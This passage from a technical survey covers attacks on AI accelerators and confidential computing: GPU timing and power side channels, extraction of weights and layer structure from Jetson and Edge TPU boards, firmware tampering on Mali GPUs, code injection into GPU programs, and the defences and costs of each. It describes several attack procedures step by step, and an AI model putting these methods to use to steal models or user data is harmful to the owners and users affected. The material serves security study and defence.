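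A provider could make timers less precise. A clock that ticks every thousand cycles would hide a difference of 11 cycles, but an attacker can recover it by averaging many measurements. Programmers also need accurate clocks to tune their software. Some attacks don't need a clock. Invalidate+Compare compares values, and *Memory DisOrder* (Siddens, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses changes in the order of memory operations as a side channel.

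Noise makes the victim's signal harder to read. When one or two other programs launched kernels on the same GPU, the capacity of the memory-barrier channel fell from 1,570 bits per second to between 770 and 1,300, but the attack still worked. A victim could add noise deliberately by renting a second MIG instance and issuing random barriers from it. Issuing them from the model's own instance would slow the model considerably.

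Developers can also reduce the signal a victim program gives off by combining many short kernels into a few long ones, which leaves fewer launches to detect. *Behind Bars* warns that this takes a lot of engineering, especially for software that relies on NVIDIA's closed-source libraries.

Providers can also try to detect attacks. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022) suggests watching for unusual traffic on NVLink and in the caches. With MIG, each instance has its own performance counters, so a detection tool that relies on them in the victim's instance may miss an attacker in another. Nazaraliyev and colleagues suggest monitoring all instances from the host. That would be difficult in confidential mode, because the GPU turns off its performance counters and the customer doesn't trust the host.

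## Power and electromagnetic side channels

An attacker can also learn about a computation from the electricity it uses.

### Why power depends on the data

A chip represents each bit as a voltage. Changing the bit moves electrical charge, which takes energy, while a bit that stays the same uses very little. A standard approximation for the power is

P ≈ α × C × V² × f

where α is the share of the circuit that switches in each clock cycle, C is the circuit's capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. Both the operation and the data affect α. Multiplying matrices switches more of the chip than waiting for memory does, and writing a number to a register takes more energy if more of its bits differ from the old ones. The changing current also produces an electromagnetic field, which a small probe can pick up near the chip.

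*Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two main ways to analyse these signals. In simple power analysis, the attacker looks for visible features in a recording, such as the boundary between two layers. Correlation analysis can recover individual values, but the attacker generally needs to know the inputs.

For example, suppose a register holds a running total of 12 (00001100 in binary), and the chip is about to add an input of 3 multiplied by a secret weight. If the weight is 1, the total becomes 15 (00001111) and two bits change. If the weight is 2, it becomes 18 (00010010) and four bits change. The attacker predicts how many bits will change for every possible weight, then repeats the process with many different inputs. The predictions for the correct weight should match the recordings best.

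The attacker needs many recordings because the signal is weak. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites signal-to-noise ratios below 0.001 on small devices. On a GPU, thousands of threads run at once and their signals mix. A model also contains far more secret values than a 128- or 256-bit encryption key.

An attacker with physical access can take measurements with a probe held near the chip. An attacker with only software access may be able to read the power or clock speed that the machine reports. A program without access to those readings can still time how long part of the chip takes to wake from a power-saving state.

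### Weights from NVIDIA's Jetson boards

In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) extracted a neural network's weights from a GPU through a physical side channel, which they believe nobody had done before. They attacked the Jetson Nano and Jetson Orin Nano, small NVIDIA computers that run models inside other devices. They removed each board's heat sink, cooled the board with a fan instead, and placed a probe between capacitors near the GPU.

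The attacker first practises on an identical board with weights of their own choice, to learn when each weight affects the signal. The researchers analysed NVIDIA's compiled software to find the order in which it adds the products. They then recorded the signal from the victim board as it processed known inputs, and tested about 35,000 possible values for each 16-bit weight.

The researchers targeted EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition model. On the Orin Nano, they extracted only the first layer. That board's GPU combines up to four 8-bit weights in one instruction, so an attacker on a deeper layer would have to guess four weights at once, from about 4.3 billion combinations. Carefully chosen inputs could reduce this number, but the researchers did not test this in deeper layers.

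Neither attack recovered a whole model. At six minutes per weight, one computer would need more than 11 years to extract a million weights, and EfficientNet-B0 has several million. But the work is easy to divide among many computers, and the researchers consider full extraction possible for a well-funded company or state. NVIDIA acknowledged the findings and advised users to follow its guidelines for preventing physical access.

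### Network structure from Google's Edge TPU

In *TPUXtract* (2025), Kurian, Dubey and colleagues recovered the structure of models, but not their weights, from Google's Edge TPU, a small accelerator for embedded devices. They removed the fan and heat sink, scanned the chip's surface for the strongest signal, and placed their probe there.

Each layer has about 5,500 possible combinations of type and settings. Its signal also depends on the earlier layers, because they determine the size of its input. A classifier trained in advance would have to recognise tens of millions of combinations for just two layers. Kurian and colleagues instead identified the layers in order. They ran every possible first layer on the device, recorded each one's signal once, and kept the layer whose signal best matched the victim's. They then kept that layer fixed and repeated the process for the next.

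| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano | Edge TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the probe | Between capacitors on the board | Between capacitors on the board | Over the chip |
| Recovered | 9,564 weights and biases from two layers | 316 weights from one layer | Type and settings of each layer |
| Recordings | Up to 20 million | Up to 3 million | One per combination tested |
| Time | 10 days of recording, then 6 minutes per weight | 1 day of recording, then 5 minutes per weight | About 3 hours per layer |
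| Accuracy | Correct value ranked first | Correct value ranked first | 99.91% |

Neither paper gives the probe's distance in figures, but both attacks required someone to open the device and work right beside the chip.

The 99.91% is an average over 18 image models with 28 to 242 layers. The errors were small. For example, the attack identified a layer with 965 outputs as having 963. But the researchers assumed that when a layer has two inputs, the attacker would correctly guess which earlier layers feed into it, and the signal doesn't always show this. The attacker also has to run their own models on the device. At three hours per layer, attacking the largest model would take about a month.

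The Edge TPU's electromagnetic field can also reveal user data. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues used it to reconstruct images that the chip was processing. Their method uses a generative neural network, which can fill in plausible details, so a convincing reconstruction may be inaccurate in places.

### How far this is from a data-centre GPU

Horvath and colleagues expect their method to work on larger GPUs with more effort, but have not tested this. The attacker would need to locate each streaming multiprocessor (the GPU's main compute unit) and might need several probes to cover them all. The Jetson Nano has one streaming multiprocessor and the Orin Nano has eight, while an H100 has more than 100.

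The models are also much larger. At six minutes per weight, recovering all the weights of a 70-billion-weight model would take about 800,000 years of computing time. A dishonest technician with access to the server would probably find it easier to attach an interposer to the CPU's memory bus.

Recovering a model's architecture is more realistic. In 2022, Maia, Xiao and colleagues took electromagnetic measurements of four NVIDIA desktop GPUs, from the GTX 960 to the Titan V. These cards are much closer to a server GPU than a Jetson is. According to the summary in *TPUXtract*, the team recovered the arrangement of the layers and some activation functions (the simple functions that a network applies to each layer's output), but recovered detailed settings only for convolutional layers.

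### Power and clock readings in software

Many processors report their energy use to software. The PLATYPUS attack used Intel's energy readings to extract secrets from programs inside SGX. *THOR* (Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary users can no longer see these readings. As with performance counters, this restriction doesn't stop a hostile host.

Another attack, Hertzbleed, relies on timing a program and needs no power readings. A CPU that draws too much power lowers its clock speed, so a program can run slower when it processes values that take more energy. Later work extended the method to graphics processors built into CPUs. Dizani and colleagues put Hertzbleed's maximum rate at 10.5 bits per hour, at which leaking one megabyte would take about 87 years.

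It is unclear whether the host can still read a GPU's power, clock speed or temperature in confidential mode. The driver that normally provides these readings runs inside the CVM, where the host can't use it. But the baseboard management controller still gets anonymous information about the card's health, which could include temperature or power. Some of the registers that Gu and colleagues could still read on the H100 might also hold such readings.

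The operator can also measure the server's power draw, which no GPU setting can hide. If the server has only one customer, these measurements would probably show when the model is working and for how long. The host can already estimate both from traffic on the encrypted link.

Server power readings are much less likely to reveal weights. Horvath and colleagues needed at least 5 billion samples per second to see any leakage on the Jetson boards, far more than an ordinary power meter takes. But PLATYPUS extracted secrets from readings taken much less often than a laboratory oscilloscope's, so server readings may still pose some risk. No published study appears to have exploited the power, clock or temperature readings of a GPU in confidential mode.

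### GATEBLEED and power gating

Recent Intel Xeon CPUs have a matrix-multiplication unit called AMX in each core. When AMX is idle for a while, the CPU turns parts of it off to save energy, which is called power gating. The next program to use AMX has to wait for those parts to turn back on. GATEBLEED (Kalyanapu et al.) reports that one AMX multiplication took about 50 clock cycles immediately after another, but as many as 20,000 after a long pause, with three intermediate stages at about 600, 6,000 and 9,000 cycles.

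The attacker runs an ordinary program on the same core as the victim's model, and the operating system switches between the two. The attacker's program times its own AMX multiplication, which is fast if the model used AMX recently and slow if it did not. The attacker doesn't need a probe, administrator rights, power readings or access to the model's answers.

The researchers used this for membership inference, or working out whether a particular example was in a model's training data. They built a 24-layer Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, that stops after layer 12 if it is already confident. Models tend to be more confident about examples they trained on, so an early stop suggests the example was in the training data. The attack was right 81% of the time. It identified 78% of the training examples and wrongly flagged 16% of the others. A model that always runs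 every layer wouldn't give this signal.

They also attacked a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input to one of several sub-networks called experts. Their model had two experts, one with 24 layers and the other with 10 to 22. The attack always identified the chosen expert when the two differed by at least eight layers. Accuracy fell to 82% when they differed by four layers, and to 46%, no better than guessing, when they differed by two.

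The model was also small, and the researchers trained it on only 784 sentences. Most large mixture-of-experts models have experts of equal size, so the 100% figure probably doesn't apply to them.

The delays are also visible when AMX runs inside SGX. Intel confirmed the findings, and Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that mitigates the most serious variants.

A related attack, THOR, relies on AMX multiplying faster when more of the numbers are zero. A thousand multiplications took about 54,000 cycles with no zeros and 38,700 with only zeros. By sending chosen inputs to a model and timing its responses, Dizani and colleagues found which of 64 weights were zero in 50 minutes. They did not recover the values of the other weights, and their model had only one layer. The attacker doesn't need to share a core with the victim, and the attack still worked after Lenovo's update.

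### Defences and their costs

CPU makers can prevent GATEBLEED by keeping AMX in the same power state all the time, and operating systems can reset it whenever a core switches programs. Kalyanapu and colleagues measured the cost of each option:

| Defence | Extra power | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Keep AMX fully on | Up to 12% | None |
| Keep AMX in its deepest power-saving state | None | 35% |
| Reset at each switch, fewer than 10 switches per second | Under 2% | Under 2% |
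| Reset at each switch, about 1,000 switches per second | 11.6% | 30% |

Keeping AMX on also protects against THOR, because its timing differences are only large enough to measure when the unit has been idle.

Restricting access to power readings takes little effort and stops ordinary programs from using them. Chip makers can also add noise to the readings, which helps against administrators too, but neither measure affects an attacker with a probe.

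Masking protects against probes by splitting each secret into random parts. For example, a chip could store the weight 13 as 200 and 69, which add up to 13 if it discards multiples of 256. The chip picks new parts each time, so the power used to process either part alone doesn't depend on the weight. Lee and colleagues report that one optimised accelerator with masking needed 64% more chip area and 5.5 times as much energy. Researchers have mostly tested masking on small designs, and the overhead could be higher for large models that use floating-point numbers.

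Shuffling performs the multiplications in a random order, so the attacker doesn't know which part of a recording corresponds to which weight. Like masking, it usually needs changes to the hardware and a constant supply of random numbers.

Existing Edge TPUs can't do either, so three of the TPUXtract researchers developed a defence that needs no new hardware (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025, *No TPU Left Behind*). They trained several versions of each layer and had the device choose among them at random for each input. Accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points, but the models ran 2.6 to 5.6 times slower.

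A statistical score above 4.5 counts as detectable leakage. Using two versions of each layer in a small network lowered the second layer's score from 312 to 101, but the first layer's only from 155 to 152. Using eight very different versions brought most of the second layer below 4.5.

That last test used 20,000 recordings, and the score grows with the square root of the number of recordings. With 20 million, the number needed for some weights on the Jetson Nano, the same leak would score about 32 times higher. The defence slows an attack, but an attacker who collects enough recordings might still succeed.

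Horvath and colleagues also suggest metal shielding, but don't measure how well it works or what it costs. Shielding weakens the field outside the device, but an attacker who can open the device may be able to remove it. Their cheapest suggestion, for models with 16-bit weights, is a software change that starts each running total at the layer's bias (a secret constant normally added at the end) instead of at zero. The attacker would then have to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of combinations from about 65,000 to about 4.3 billion.

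## Loading unauthorised code onto the accelerator

Encrypting the link to an accelerator protects data only in transit. The data is in plaintext inside the chip, so an unauthorised program running there can read it without the measurements and guesswork that a side channel requires.

An attacker can run unauthorised code on an accelerator by replacing the firmware on the chip's control processors, by running an extra compute program beside the victim's, or by altering the code or commands of a program the owner has approved. Before GPUs had a confidential mode, Zhu, Kim and colleagues (2017) showed in *Understanding the Security of Discrete GPUs* that malware could run on a GPU, stay there undetected for a long time and, under certain circumstances, get past the IOMMU.

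### MOLE: replacing a Mali GPU's firmware

Arm's Mali GPUs contain a small microcontroller that schedules tasks and allocates resources. When the GPU starts, the operating system's driver loads the microcontroller's firmware from an ordinary file. *MOLE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether an attacker could tamper with this firmware and what memory the tampered firmware could reach.

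They targeted TEEs that researchers had built for Mali GPUs. One example is *StrongBox* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022), which builds on TrustZone, Arm's division of a chip into a secure world and a normal one. StrongBox needs no new hardware and slowed several benchmarks by 4.70% to 15.26%. Some of the researchers behind it later worked on MOLE.

TEEs of this type trust only about 5,000 lines of code and treat the operating system as hostile. The user's data passes through the untrusted driver in encrypted form. The trusted code then blocks outside access to a region of memory, decrypts the data into it and lets the GPU process it. The data is therefore always either encrypted or in protected memory. However, the designers left a gap by treating the microcontroller as part of the trusted GPU, although its firmware came from the untrusted driver.

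Lu and colleagues tested this in three steps:

1. They changed the firmware to write a marker value to ordinary memory when the GPU reset. It did so, which showed that nothing verified the firmware.
2. They had it write the same value to memory that the TEE protected. This also worked, so the protection didn't apply to the microcontroller.
3. They attached their own code to the signal that announces a new task, so that it ran whenever the victim submitted work.

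An attacker with kernel privileges could therefore load altered firmware, wait for the TEE to decrypt the victim's data, and read it from the protected region. *FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) gives a theft rate of over 40 MB/s and notes that the firmware could also change a model's results without any outward sign. Copying a 4 GB model takes 100 seconds at 40 MB/s, but would take about a week over the NVLink covert channel, the fastest of those compared earlier.

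The attacker first needs control of the kernel, which a malicious app may be able to get. *PhantomMap* (Hu, Tang and colleagues) used weaknesses in how the Mali driver assigns memory to turn 13 known kernel bugs into 15 working exploits, each of which gave an unprivileged Android app control of the kernel. Vendors have patched those 13 bugs.

Lu and colleagues demonstrated the MOLE attack only on Mali GPUs, not on NVIDIA's confidential GPUs, although Hasan describes the weakness as affecting cloud accelerators too.

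They also criticise how Mali firmware reaches users. Arm gives it to device makers under confidentiality agreements, and the device makers pass it on to developers and users, who can't inspect it because it is closed source. Some post the file on GitHub, so an attacker could trick people into downloading a fake copy.

### FAARM, a proposed fix

The obvious remedy is to check the firmware's signature before it runs. Lu and colleagues point out that this check has to be inside the TEE, but the code that handles firmware is about 60,000 lines long, 12 times the size of the whole TEE. Every added line could contain a bug that defeats the protection.

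Hasan's design moves only the firmware check into the secure monitor, the most privileged software on an Arm chip. The vendor signs each firmware file together with a short description that includes its version number. The driver still fetches the file but must hand it to the monitor, which calculates the file's hash, verifies the signature with a stored public key, and rejects any version that is not newer than the last one it accepted. The monitor then writes the firmware to the microcontroller's memory and locks that memory so the driver can't swap the file after the check.

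The hash and signature took 1.34 milliseconds on average and the lock took another 0.22, for a total of 1.56 milliseconds. A GPU typically takes more than 100 milliseconds to start, so the delay adds less than 2% to the startup time. In 50 attempts at each type of attack, the design blocked every altered or outdated file.

These results come from a software simulation on Google Colab, a cloud computing service, with no Mali GPU involved. The timings could differ on a phone's processor. Hasan acknowledges that a chip without hardware write protection could not fully prevent tampering while the power is cycled, and that a flaw in the secure monitor would defeat the whole scheme.

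As written, the version rule rejects a version equal to the last one accepted, so the same firmware would fail the check the next time the GPU started. A real implementation would have to accept equal versions and refuse only older ones. Arm or the device makers would also have to sign their firmware and manage the keys.

### NVIDIA's signed boot chain

NVIDIA's confidential GPUs are designed to reject altered firmware, even though a hostile host can offer them any file it likes. Each processor starts only after a trusted component has checked its firmware. Gu and colleagues reconstructed the sequence for the H100 from the driver's code, NVIDIA's patents and a forum post by one of its engineers:

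1. **External root of trust.** Some boards have a separate security controller, Microchip's CEC1736. It checks the firmware of the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), the first of the GPU's own security processors to start.
2. **FSP.** Permanent code inside the FSP checks the same firmware again before running it. The FSP then waits for the driver.
3. **Delivery of the GSP's firmware.** The driver puts two programs for the GPU System Processor (GSP) in unprotected memory. It sends the FSP the address of the first, a small loader, with its hashes, public keys and signatures.
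4. **GSP loader.** The FSP copies the loader, verifies its signature and allows it to run.
5. **GSP.** The loader copies the second, larger program into the GPU's memory, verifies it and starts it. The GSP can then manage the GPU's resources. It also agrees on the session keys with the driver.
6. **SEC2.** The GSP starts SEC2, which creates the compute protected region (CPR), switches on confidential mode, signs attestation reports and checks signed commands from the CPU.

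In steps 4 and 5, the GPU copies each program before checking it. If it checked the program in shared memory first, the host could substitute another program before the GPU made the copy.

Outsiders can confirm only part of this because the step from the GSP to SEC2 happens entirely inside the chip. NVIDIA attributed attestation and the setup of confidential mode to the FSP in a talk, but to SEC2 in its patents. Gu and colleagues think that NVIDIA moved these jobs as the design developed, and argue that the choice of processor does not affect security because both are inside the trusted boundary. The driver's code suggests that SEC2 can also start the GSP on Blackwell GPUs.

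How the FSP authenticates the public keys is also undisclosed. The keys arrive with the firmware, so without a check on them, an attacker could sign unauthorised firmware and supply the matching key. The FSP presumably compares the keys with a value stored in the chip.

Even a perfect chain would show only that NVIDIA produced the firmware. A bug or a deliberate weakness in a signed file would pass every check, including attestation, because the reference values also come from NVIDIA. Researchers can't look for such flaws in the source code because NVIDIA doesn't publish it. Gu and colleagues don't report trying to load altered firmware, so their account describes the design but doesn't test it.

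Lu and colleagues compared the three companies' control processors:

| | Arm Mali | NVIDIA | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control processor | Microcontroller | GSP and SEC2 | Micro Engine Scheduler |
| Modified firmware | Ran without a check | SEC2 listed as verifying firmware | Not allowed |
| Public information | Closed source | Few details | Documentation published |

AMD's documentation lets researchers study what its scheduler is supposed to do, which is harder with NVIDIA's processors. But the documentation doesn't show that the firmware behaves as described, and researchers can't run modified firmware to check.

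### Extra programs on an NPU

Signed firmware doesn't control which compute programs run on the chip. A GPU in confidential mode takes programs only from the confidential virtual machine (CVM) that owns it, but many accelerators run tasks from several sources at once. *sNPU* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a more secure NPU, examines this problem in the NPUs built into phone processors and describes three things a malicious task could reach.

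An NPU in a phone shares main memory with the CPU and can typically read the secure part, which may hold data such as the measurements used for face recognition. A task running on the NPU can read that data unless something restricts the addresses it can request.

The scratchpad is the NPU's fast local memory, where it keeps the weights and inputs it is working on. Software decides which task uses which entries, so a compromised driver could give an attacker's task an entry that another task is still using. A task can also read data left by an earlier task if it reads an entry before writing to it, as in LeftoverLocals. Encrypting main memory doesn't help, because the NPU decrypts data before putting it in the scratchpad.

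**The on-chip network.** An NPU with several cores can split a model's layers among them and send intermediate results directly from core to core. Suppose cores 1 to 4 sit in a row above cores 5 to 8, and a model's program is written for the square formed by cores 1, 2, 5 and 6, with the upper two sending their results to the cores below. If a malicious driver assigns the model cores 1 to 4 instead, cores 1 and 2 still send their results to cores 5 and 6, where an attacker's task could receive them. The model's code is unchanged, so checking the code alone would not reveal the attack.

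Feng and colleagues infer these attacks from how NPUs work and don't report carrying them out on a commercial chip. Phone makers currently defend against them by switching the whole NPU between the secure and normal worlds, so secure and ordinary tasks can't run at the same time.

sNPU allows both at once by marking each core and each scratchpad entry with one bit, 1 for secure and 0 for normal. In a core's own scratchpad, a task can't read an entry whose bit differs from the core's. It can overwrite the entry, but this destroys the old contents and changes the bit to match. In a shared scratchpad, normal cores can neither read nor write secure entries. Messages between cores also include the sender's bit, and a core rejects any message whose bit doesn't match its own.

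Registers inside the NPU record which ranges of main memory a task may use. The NPU checks each request once, whereas an IOMMU checks every 64-byte piece. A trusted program called the NPU Monitor verifies the hash of a secure task's code before loading it, and confirms that the assigned cores have the arrangement the model requires. The Monitor has 12,854 lines of code, most of them for encryption, compared with 631,063 for one open-source NPU driver.

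The researchers simulated the design on reprogrammable chips and compared its cost with that of existing methods:

| Protection | Existing method and slowdown | sNPU slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Main memory | IOMMU, nearly 10% to 20% | None measured |
| Scratchpad | Saving and clearing it after each small block of work, about 25% | None measured |
| Data sent between cores | Passing it through shared memory, which takes longer than direct messages | None compared with unprotected messages |

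The added hardware took up about 1% more on-chip memory. However, one bit can separate only two groups. The NPU Monitor keeps secure tasks apart from one another in software, but it does not check normal tasks. Two normal apps would both have the bit set to 0, so the hardware would not stop one from reading the other's scratchpad entries. More bits would allow more groups but take up more of the chip. The design also does not cover side channels or physical attacks.

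### Injecting code into an approved program

An attacker may not need to load a separate program if they can change one that is already running. Programmers write GPU software mostly in languages based on C and C++, which don't automatically check that data fits in the space reserved for it. If a program reserves 1,024 bytes for an input and copies in 1,100, the last 76 overwrite whatever comes next in memory. This is a buffer overflow, and attackers have used it against CPU software for decades.

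CPUs now mark each page of memory as either writable or executable, so data that an attacker writes can't run as code. Guo, Zhang and Yang (2024), in *GPU Memory Exploitation for Fun and Profit*, found that on newer NVIDIA GPUs, data pages were executable and code pages were writable. An attacker who could trigger an overflow might therefore send new instructions as data and make the program run them, or overwrite the program's own code. Earlier studies that had concluded NVIDIA GPUs were safe from code injection tested designs from before 2017.

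An overflow could also reach further than programmers would expect. An overflow in one type of memory could affect data in another, and one thread could reach another thread's local memory, even though CUDA gives each thread its own.

Separating code from data would not fully solve the problem, because an attacker can also chain together fragments of code already in memory. Every CUDA program loads some functions from NVIDIA's driver library onto the GPU, and Guo and colleagues found fragments there that read and write memory. They used their techniques to change a neural network's weights, which in the worst cases made it no more accurate than random guessing. They had turned off the randomisation of GPU addresses while analysing the memory system, which made memory locations easier to predict. They told NVIDIA in October 2023, and the company acknowledged the work.

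Confidential mode gives little protection against this kind of attack. The harmful input could come from an ordinary user of the service, in which case the CVM would encrypt it and the GPU would decrypt it like any other request. Attestation happens before the program starts, so the attestation report wouldn't show later changes to the program's code. A loader that accepts only signed programs, such as the one Anthropic plans, wouldn't detect those changes either.

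Injected code would have the same access as the program it took over, including to the weights and possibly to other users' prompts. The GPU blocks writes outside the CPR, so the code couldn't copy this data to where the host could read it, but it might be able to hide the data in the answers it returned to the attacker. No published attack appears to have done this on a confidential GPU.

### From the GPU program to the host

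*GHost in the Shell*, a later paper by Roh, Choi and colleagues, describes a way for injected code to get out of the GPU through a Linux feature called Heterogeneous Memory Management. The feature lets GPU programs directly use the memory of the CPU program that launched them, so programmers don't have to copy data back and forth. NVIDIA's open-source driver has turned it on by default since version 535 on systems with recent enough software, so it also affects programs whose developers never meant to use it.

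An attacker who controls a GPU program can use this access to take over the CPU program. Operating systems normally make that difficult by placing a program's parts at random addresses. But NVIDIA's CUDA library always placed one region at the same address, and that region contained a pointer to the program's main data area, where a table listed the addresses of everything else. The attacker could use these addresses to find and overwrite a value that determines what code the CPU runs next.

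Roh and colleagues demonstrated the attack on PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and on the Chrome browser's graphics component. An attacker doesn't always need a memory bug, because some applications let outsiders supply GPU code, as browsers do for websites. The team reported the attack to NVIDIA in June 2025 and built a defence called SHELL, which added negligible overhead. It identifies the memory a program means to share and has the driver block the GPU from accessing the rest.

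In confidential mode the GPU can't read the CVM's private memory directly, which should block the simplest form of this attack. But the driver can still move pages to the GPU for a program, so whether the attack works would depend on which pages it allows to be moved.

*CUDA, Woulda, Shoulda* (Roels, Jacobs and Volckaert, 2025) also studied attacks that reuse existing GPU code, and concluded that GPUs urgently need stronger protection. One option is to detect memory errors as they happen. *CuSafe* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested such a tool on 44 programs, including two language models. The tool slowed the programs by 13% on average and used 0.3% more memory. Earlier tools either slowed programs far more or needed features that ordinary GPUs don't have. A 13% slowdown is acceptable for testing, but an operator who has already lost some speed to confidential mode may not want it in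 production.

### Keeping the host's commands out

A hostile host might also give the GPU new commands without changing the program. The driver normally writes a list of commands in memory, adds the list's address to a queue and signals the GPU, which fetches the list and carries it out. On an ordinary GPU, a host that can write to the queue could add a command that copies the weights somewhere the host can read them.

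A GPU in confidential mode accepts work only from someone who has the session keys. To sign a command, the driver uses a secret key to calculate a short code from the command's contents. SEC2 repeats the calculation and refuses the command if the results differ. The host can read signed commands but can't change or forge them, and it can neither read nor alter encrypted ones.

Gu and colleagues traced how the two methods work together in unified virtual memory. When SEC2 sets up the protected channels, it places a fixed list of commands inside the CPR, where the host can't change it. Each later job then goes through these stages:

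1. The driver encrypts the job's commands and a short launch list, and puts both in shared memory.
2. The fixed list decrypts the launch list into the CPR.
3. The launch list decrypts the job's commands into the CPR and starts them on another copy engine.
4. A partner channel resets the first one for the next job, and the GPU reports completion with an encrypted signal.

The host can delay or block a job, which NVIDIA doesn't try to prevent, but it can't insert a job of its own. Even SEC2's exposed queue pointers should not let the host do so, because SEC2 checks signatures.

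Nobody outside NVIDIA has confirmed that the path for ordinary CUDA programs is equally well protected. The launch settings are a particular concern because they include the address of the code to run. On an ordinary GPU, the CPU sends these settings across the bus in plaintext. If a host could change that address in confidential mode, it could make the GPU run the wrong code without forging a program. Gu and colleagues expect the driver to encrypt the settings but couldn't confirm that it does.

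### Commands that mislead genuine firmware

A signature shows who sent a command, but an authorised sender can still send a harmful one. Imagination Technologies, which designs GPUs that several virtual machines can share, has disclosed many flaws that allow this. Its *GPU DDK* (2026) lists several from January 2025 in which one virtual machine could send improper commands that made the firmware read or write outside that machine's share of GPU memory. The company fixed them by adding checks to the firmware.

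Similar flaws continued to appear in 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2026-45195* describes how the operating system could pass the firmware an address that the operating system itself was not allowed to use. The firmware, which has more privileges, would then access it. In Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-45203*, the firmware checked the size of a command and then read the size again from shared memory, where a malicious driver could have changed it after the check. NVIDIA's boot chain avoids this mistake by copying each program before checking it.

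A flaw published in August 2026 is closer to MOLE. According to NIST's *CVE-2026-45198 Detail* (2026), it affects Imagination GPUs on chips with a TEE. When the firmware saves or retrieves its internal data, it uses a pointer stored in the normal world's memory. An attacker who controls the normal operating system can change the pointer and corrupt the data the firmware relies on. The firmware is genuine, so a signature check like FAARM's would not prevent the attack. The entry doesn't mention theft of secrets.

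No one has published an equivalent attack on NVIDIA's confidential mode. In that mode, the host can't send valid commands to the GSP, but an attacker who had broken into the CVM could. The GSP's firmware would then have to handle bad values safely in all 1,588 command types that Gu and colleagues decoded, and outsiders can't review the code that handles them.

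## Which protections the vendors offer and where they differ

At first, the H100's confidential mode protected only one GPU at a time and moved all data through bounce buffers. NVIDIA has since worked on both limitations, but the protection a customer gets depends on the GPU model, the host CPU and the driver version. Google instead protects its TPUs mainly by removing ways to access its own machines.

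### Several Blackwell GPUs in one virtual machine

Blackwell is the first NVIDIA generation that can encrypt traffic between GPUs. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a mode in which up to eight Blackwell GPUs belong to one confidential virtual machine (CVM) and exchange data over encrypted NVLink. But in its release notes from the same month, NVIDIA allowed only one B200 per CVM and called the limit temporary.

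Software support for Blackwell's NVLink encryption came after the hardware. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user with eight GPUs in a confidential VM found that NVLink did not appear. The user was promised support in a coming release and later confirmed that eight B200s worked with driver 590 and full NVLink encryption.

According to the same thread, this encryption slows transfers only slightly because NVLink on Blackwell has its own cryptographic circuits, which work at close to the link's full rate. Software encryption could not keep up with a Blackwell GPU's NVLink, which carries about 900 GB/s in each direction, almost 90 times the fastest encrypted transfer from the CPU in the B200 study.

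NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, a list for customers who run confidential containers, allows one or several B200s per virtual machine but only one RTX PRO 6000, a smaller Blackwell card. Every GPU in the server must be in confidential mode and belong to the same virtual machine. This rule keeps other customers' GPUs out of the server, which blocks attacks through shared main memory like the one Song and colleagues demonstrated. But for ordinary CVMs, the August 2025 notes allow several CVMs to share a Hopper server with one GPU each.

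NVIDIA has also published speed measurements for an HGX B300 server running a language model with 397 billion weights. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 1.0% to 7.5% across the 14 settings tested, with an average loss of just under 4%. NVIDIA advertises "up to 98%" of normal performance, but only two of the settings lost 2% or less. The company says it also measured time to first token, but leaves it out of the published table. Confidential mode clearly lengthened that wait in Mozilla's H100 tests, so the missing figures could matter to companies that run chat services.

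### What protected PCIe gives up

Protected PCIe, the eight-GPU mode for Hopper servers, leaves NVLink traffic in plaintext. It works only on air-cooled HGX servers, and the confidential VM must take all eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them. According to NVIDIA's announcement of the mode, attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs.

When GPUs split each layer of a model among them, they exchange partial results over NVLink for every token. Someone who tapped those links during inference would therefore see mostly activations, which derive from users' prompts. The weights reach each GPU over the encrypted PCIe link, but they could also cross NVLink in training, where operators often spread them over several GPUs and gather them as needed.

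In another forum thread, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a user asked whether a physical attacker could read this traffic. The reply was that they could, but with difficulty, because NVLink is proprietary and an analyser for it would be hard to buy. The attacker would probably also have to modify the circuit board, and the tap might disturb the signal enough for the customer to notice errors or a slowdown. The reply called the mode "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security".

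These obstacles are real, but estimates of what an attacker needs can be badly wrong, as the low cost of TEE.fail showed. However, Chuang and colleagues had a public standard and removable memory modules to work with, and an NVLink attacker would have neither.

Protected PCIe also can't replace its encryption keys during a session. NVIDIA warns that an attacker with physical or administrator access could collect ciphertext and try to break the encryption or the key. To get new keys, the customer has to shut down the CVM and start another.

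The application also crashes if a copy engine runs out of initialization vectors (IVs). A full 96-bit counter would last more than two trillion years at a billion messages per second, but NVIDIA treats exhaustion as a practical problem, so the part of the IV that counts messages is presumably much shorter. As of August 2025, single-GPU confidential mode on Blackwell did not support key replacement either.

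### Which Blackwell products encrypt their memory

Sources differ on whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt their own memory. NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes are the best source because they describe each product separately. According to the notes, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts traffic between the GPU and its external memory chips. The entries for the B200 and Hopper are otherwise almost the same but don't mention this encryption.

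The difference is consistent with where each GPU's memory sits. The RTX PRO 6000 uses GDDR7 chips on the circuit board around the GPU, where an attacker could probe the wiring. The B200, like the H100, has high-bandwidth memory inside the processor's package. NVIDIA's documents therefore indicate memory encryption only for the RTX PRO 6000. They don't rule it out for the B200, but the safer assumption is that a B200 holds weights in plaintext.

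In the release notes, NVIDIA doesn't name the encryption method or say whether the GPU detects altered data. If the encryption is deterministic, like the CPUs' memory encryption, an attack similar to TEE.fail might work on the GPU.

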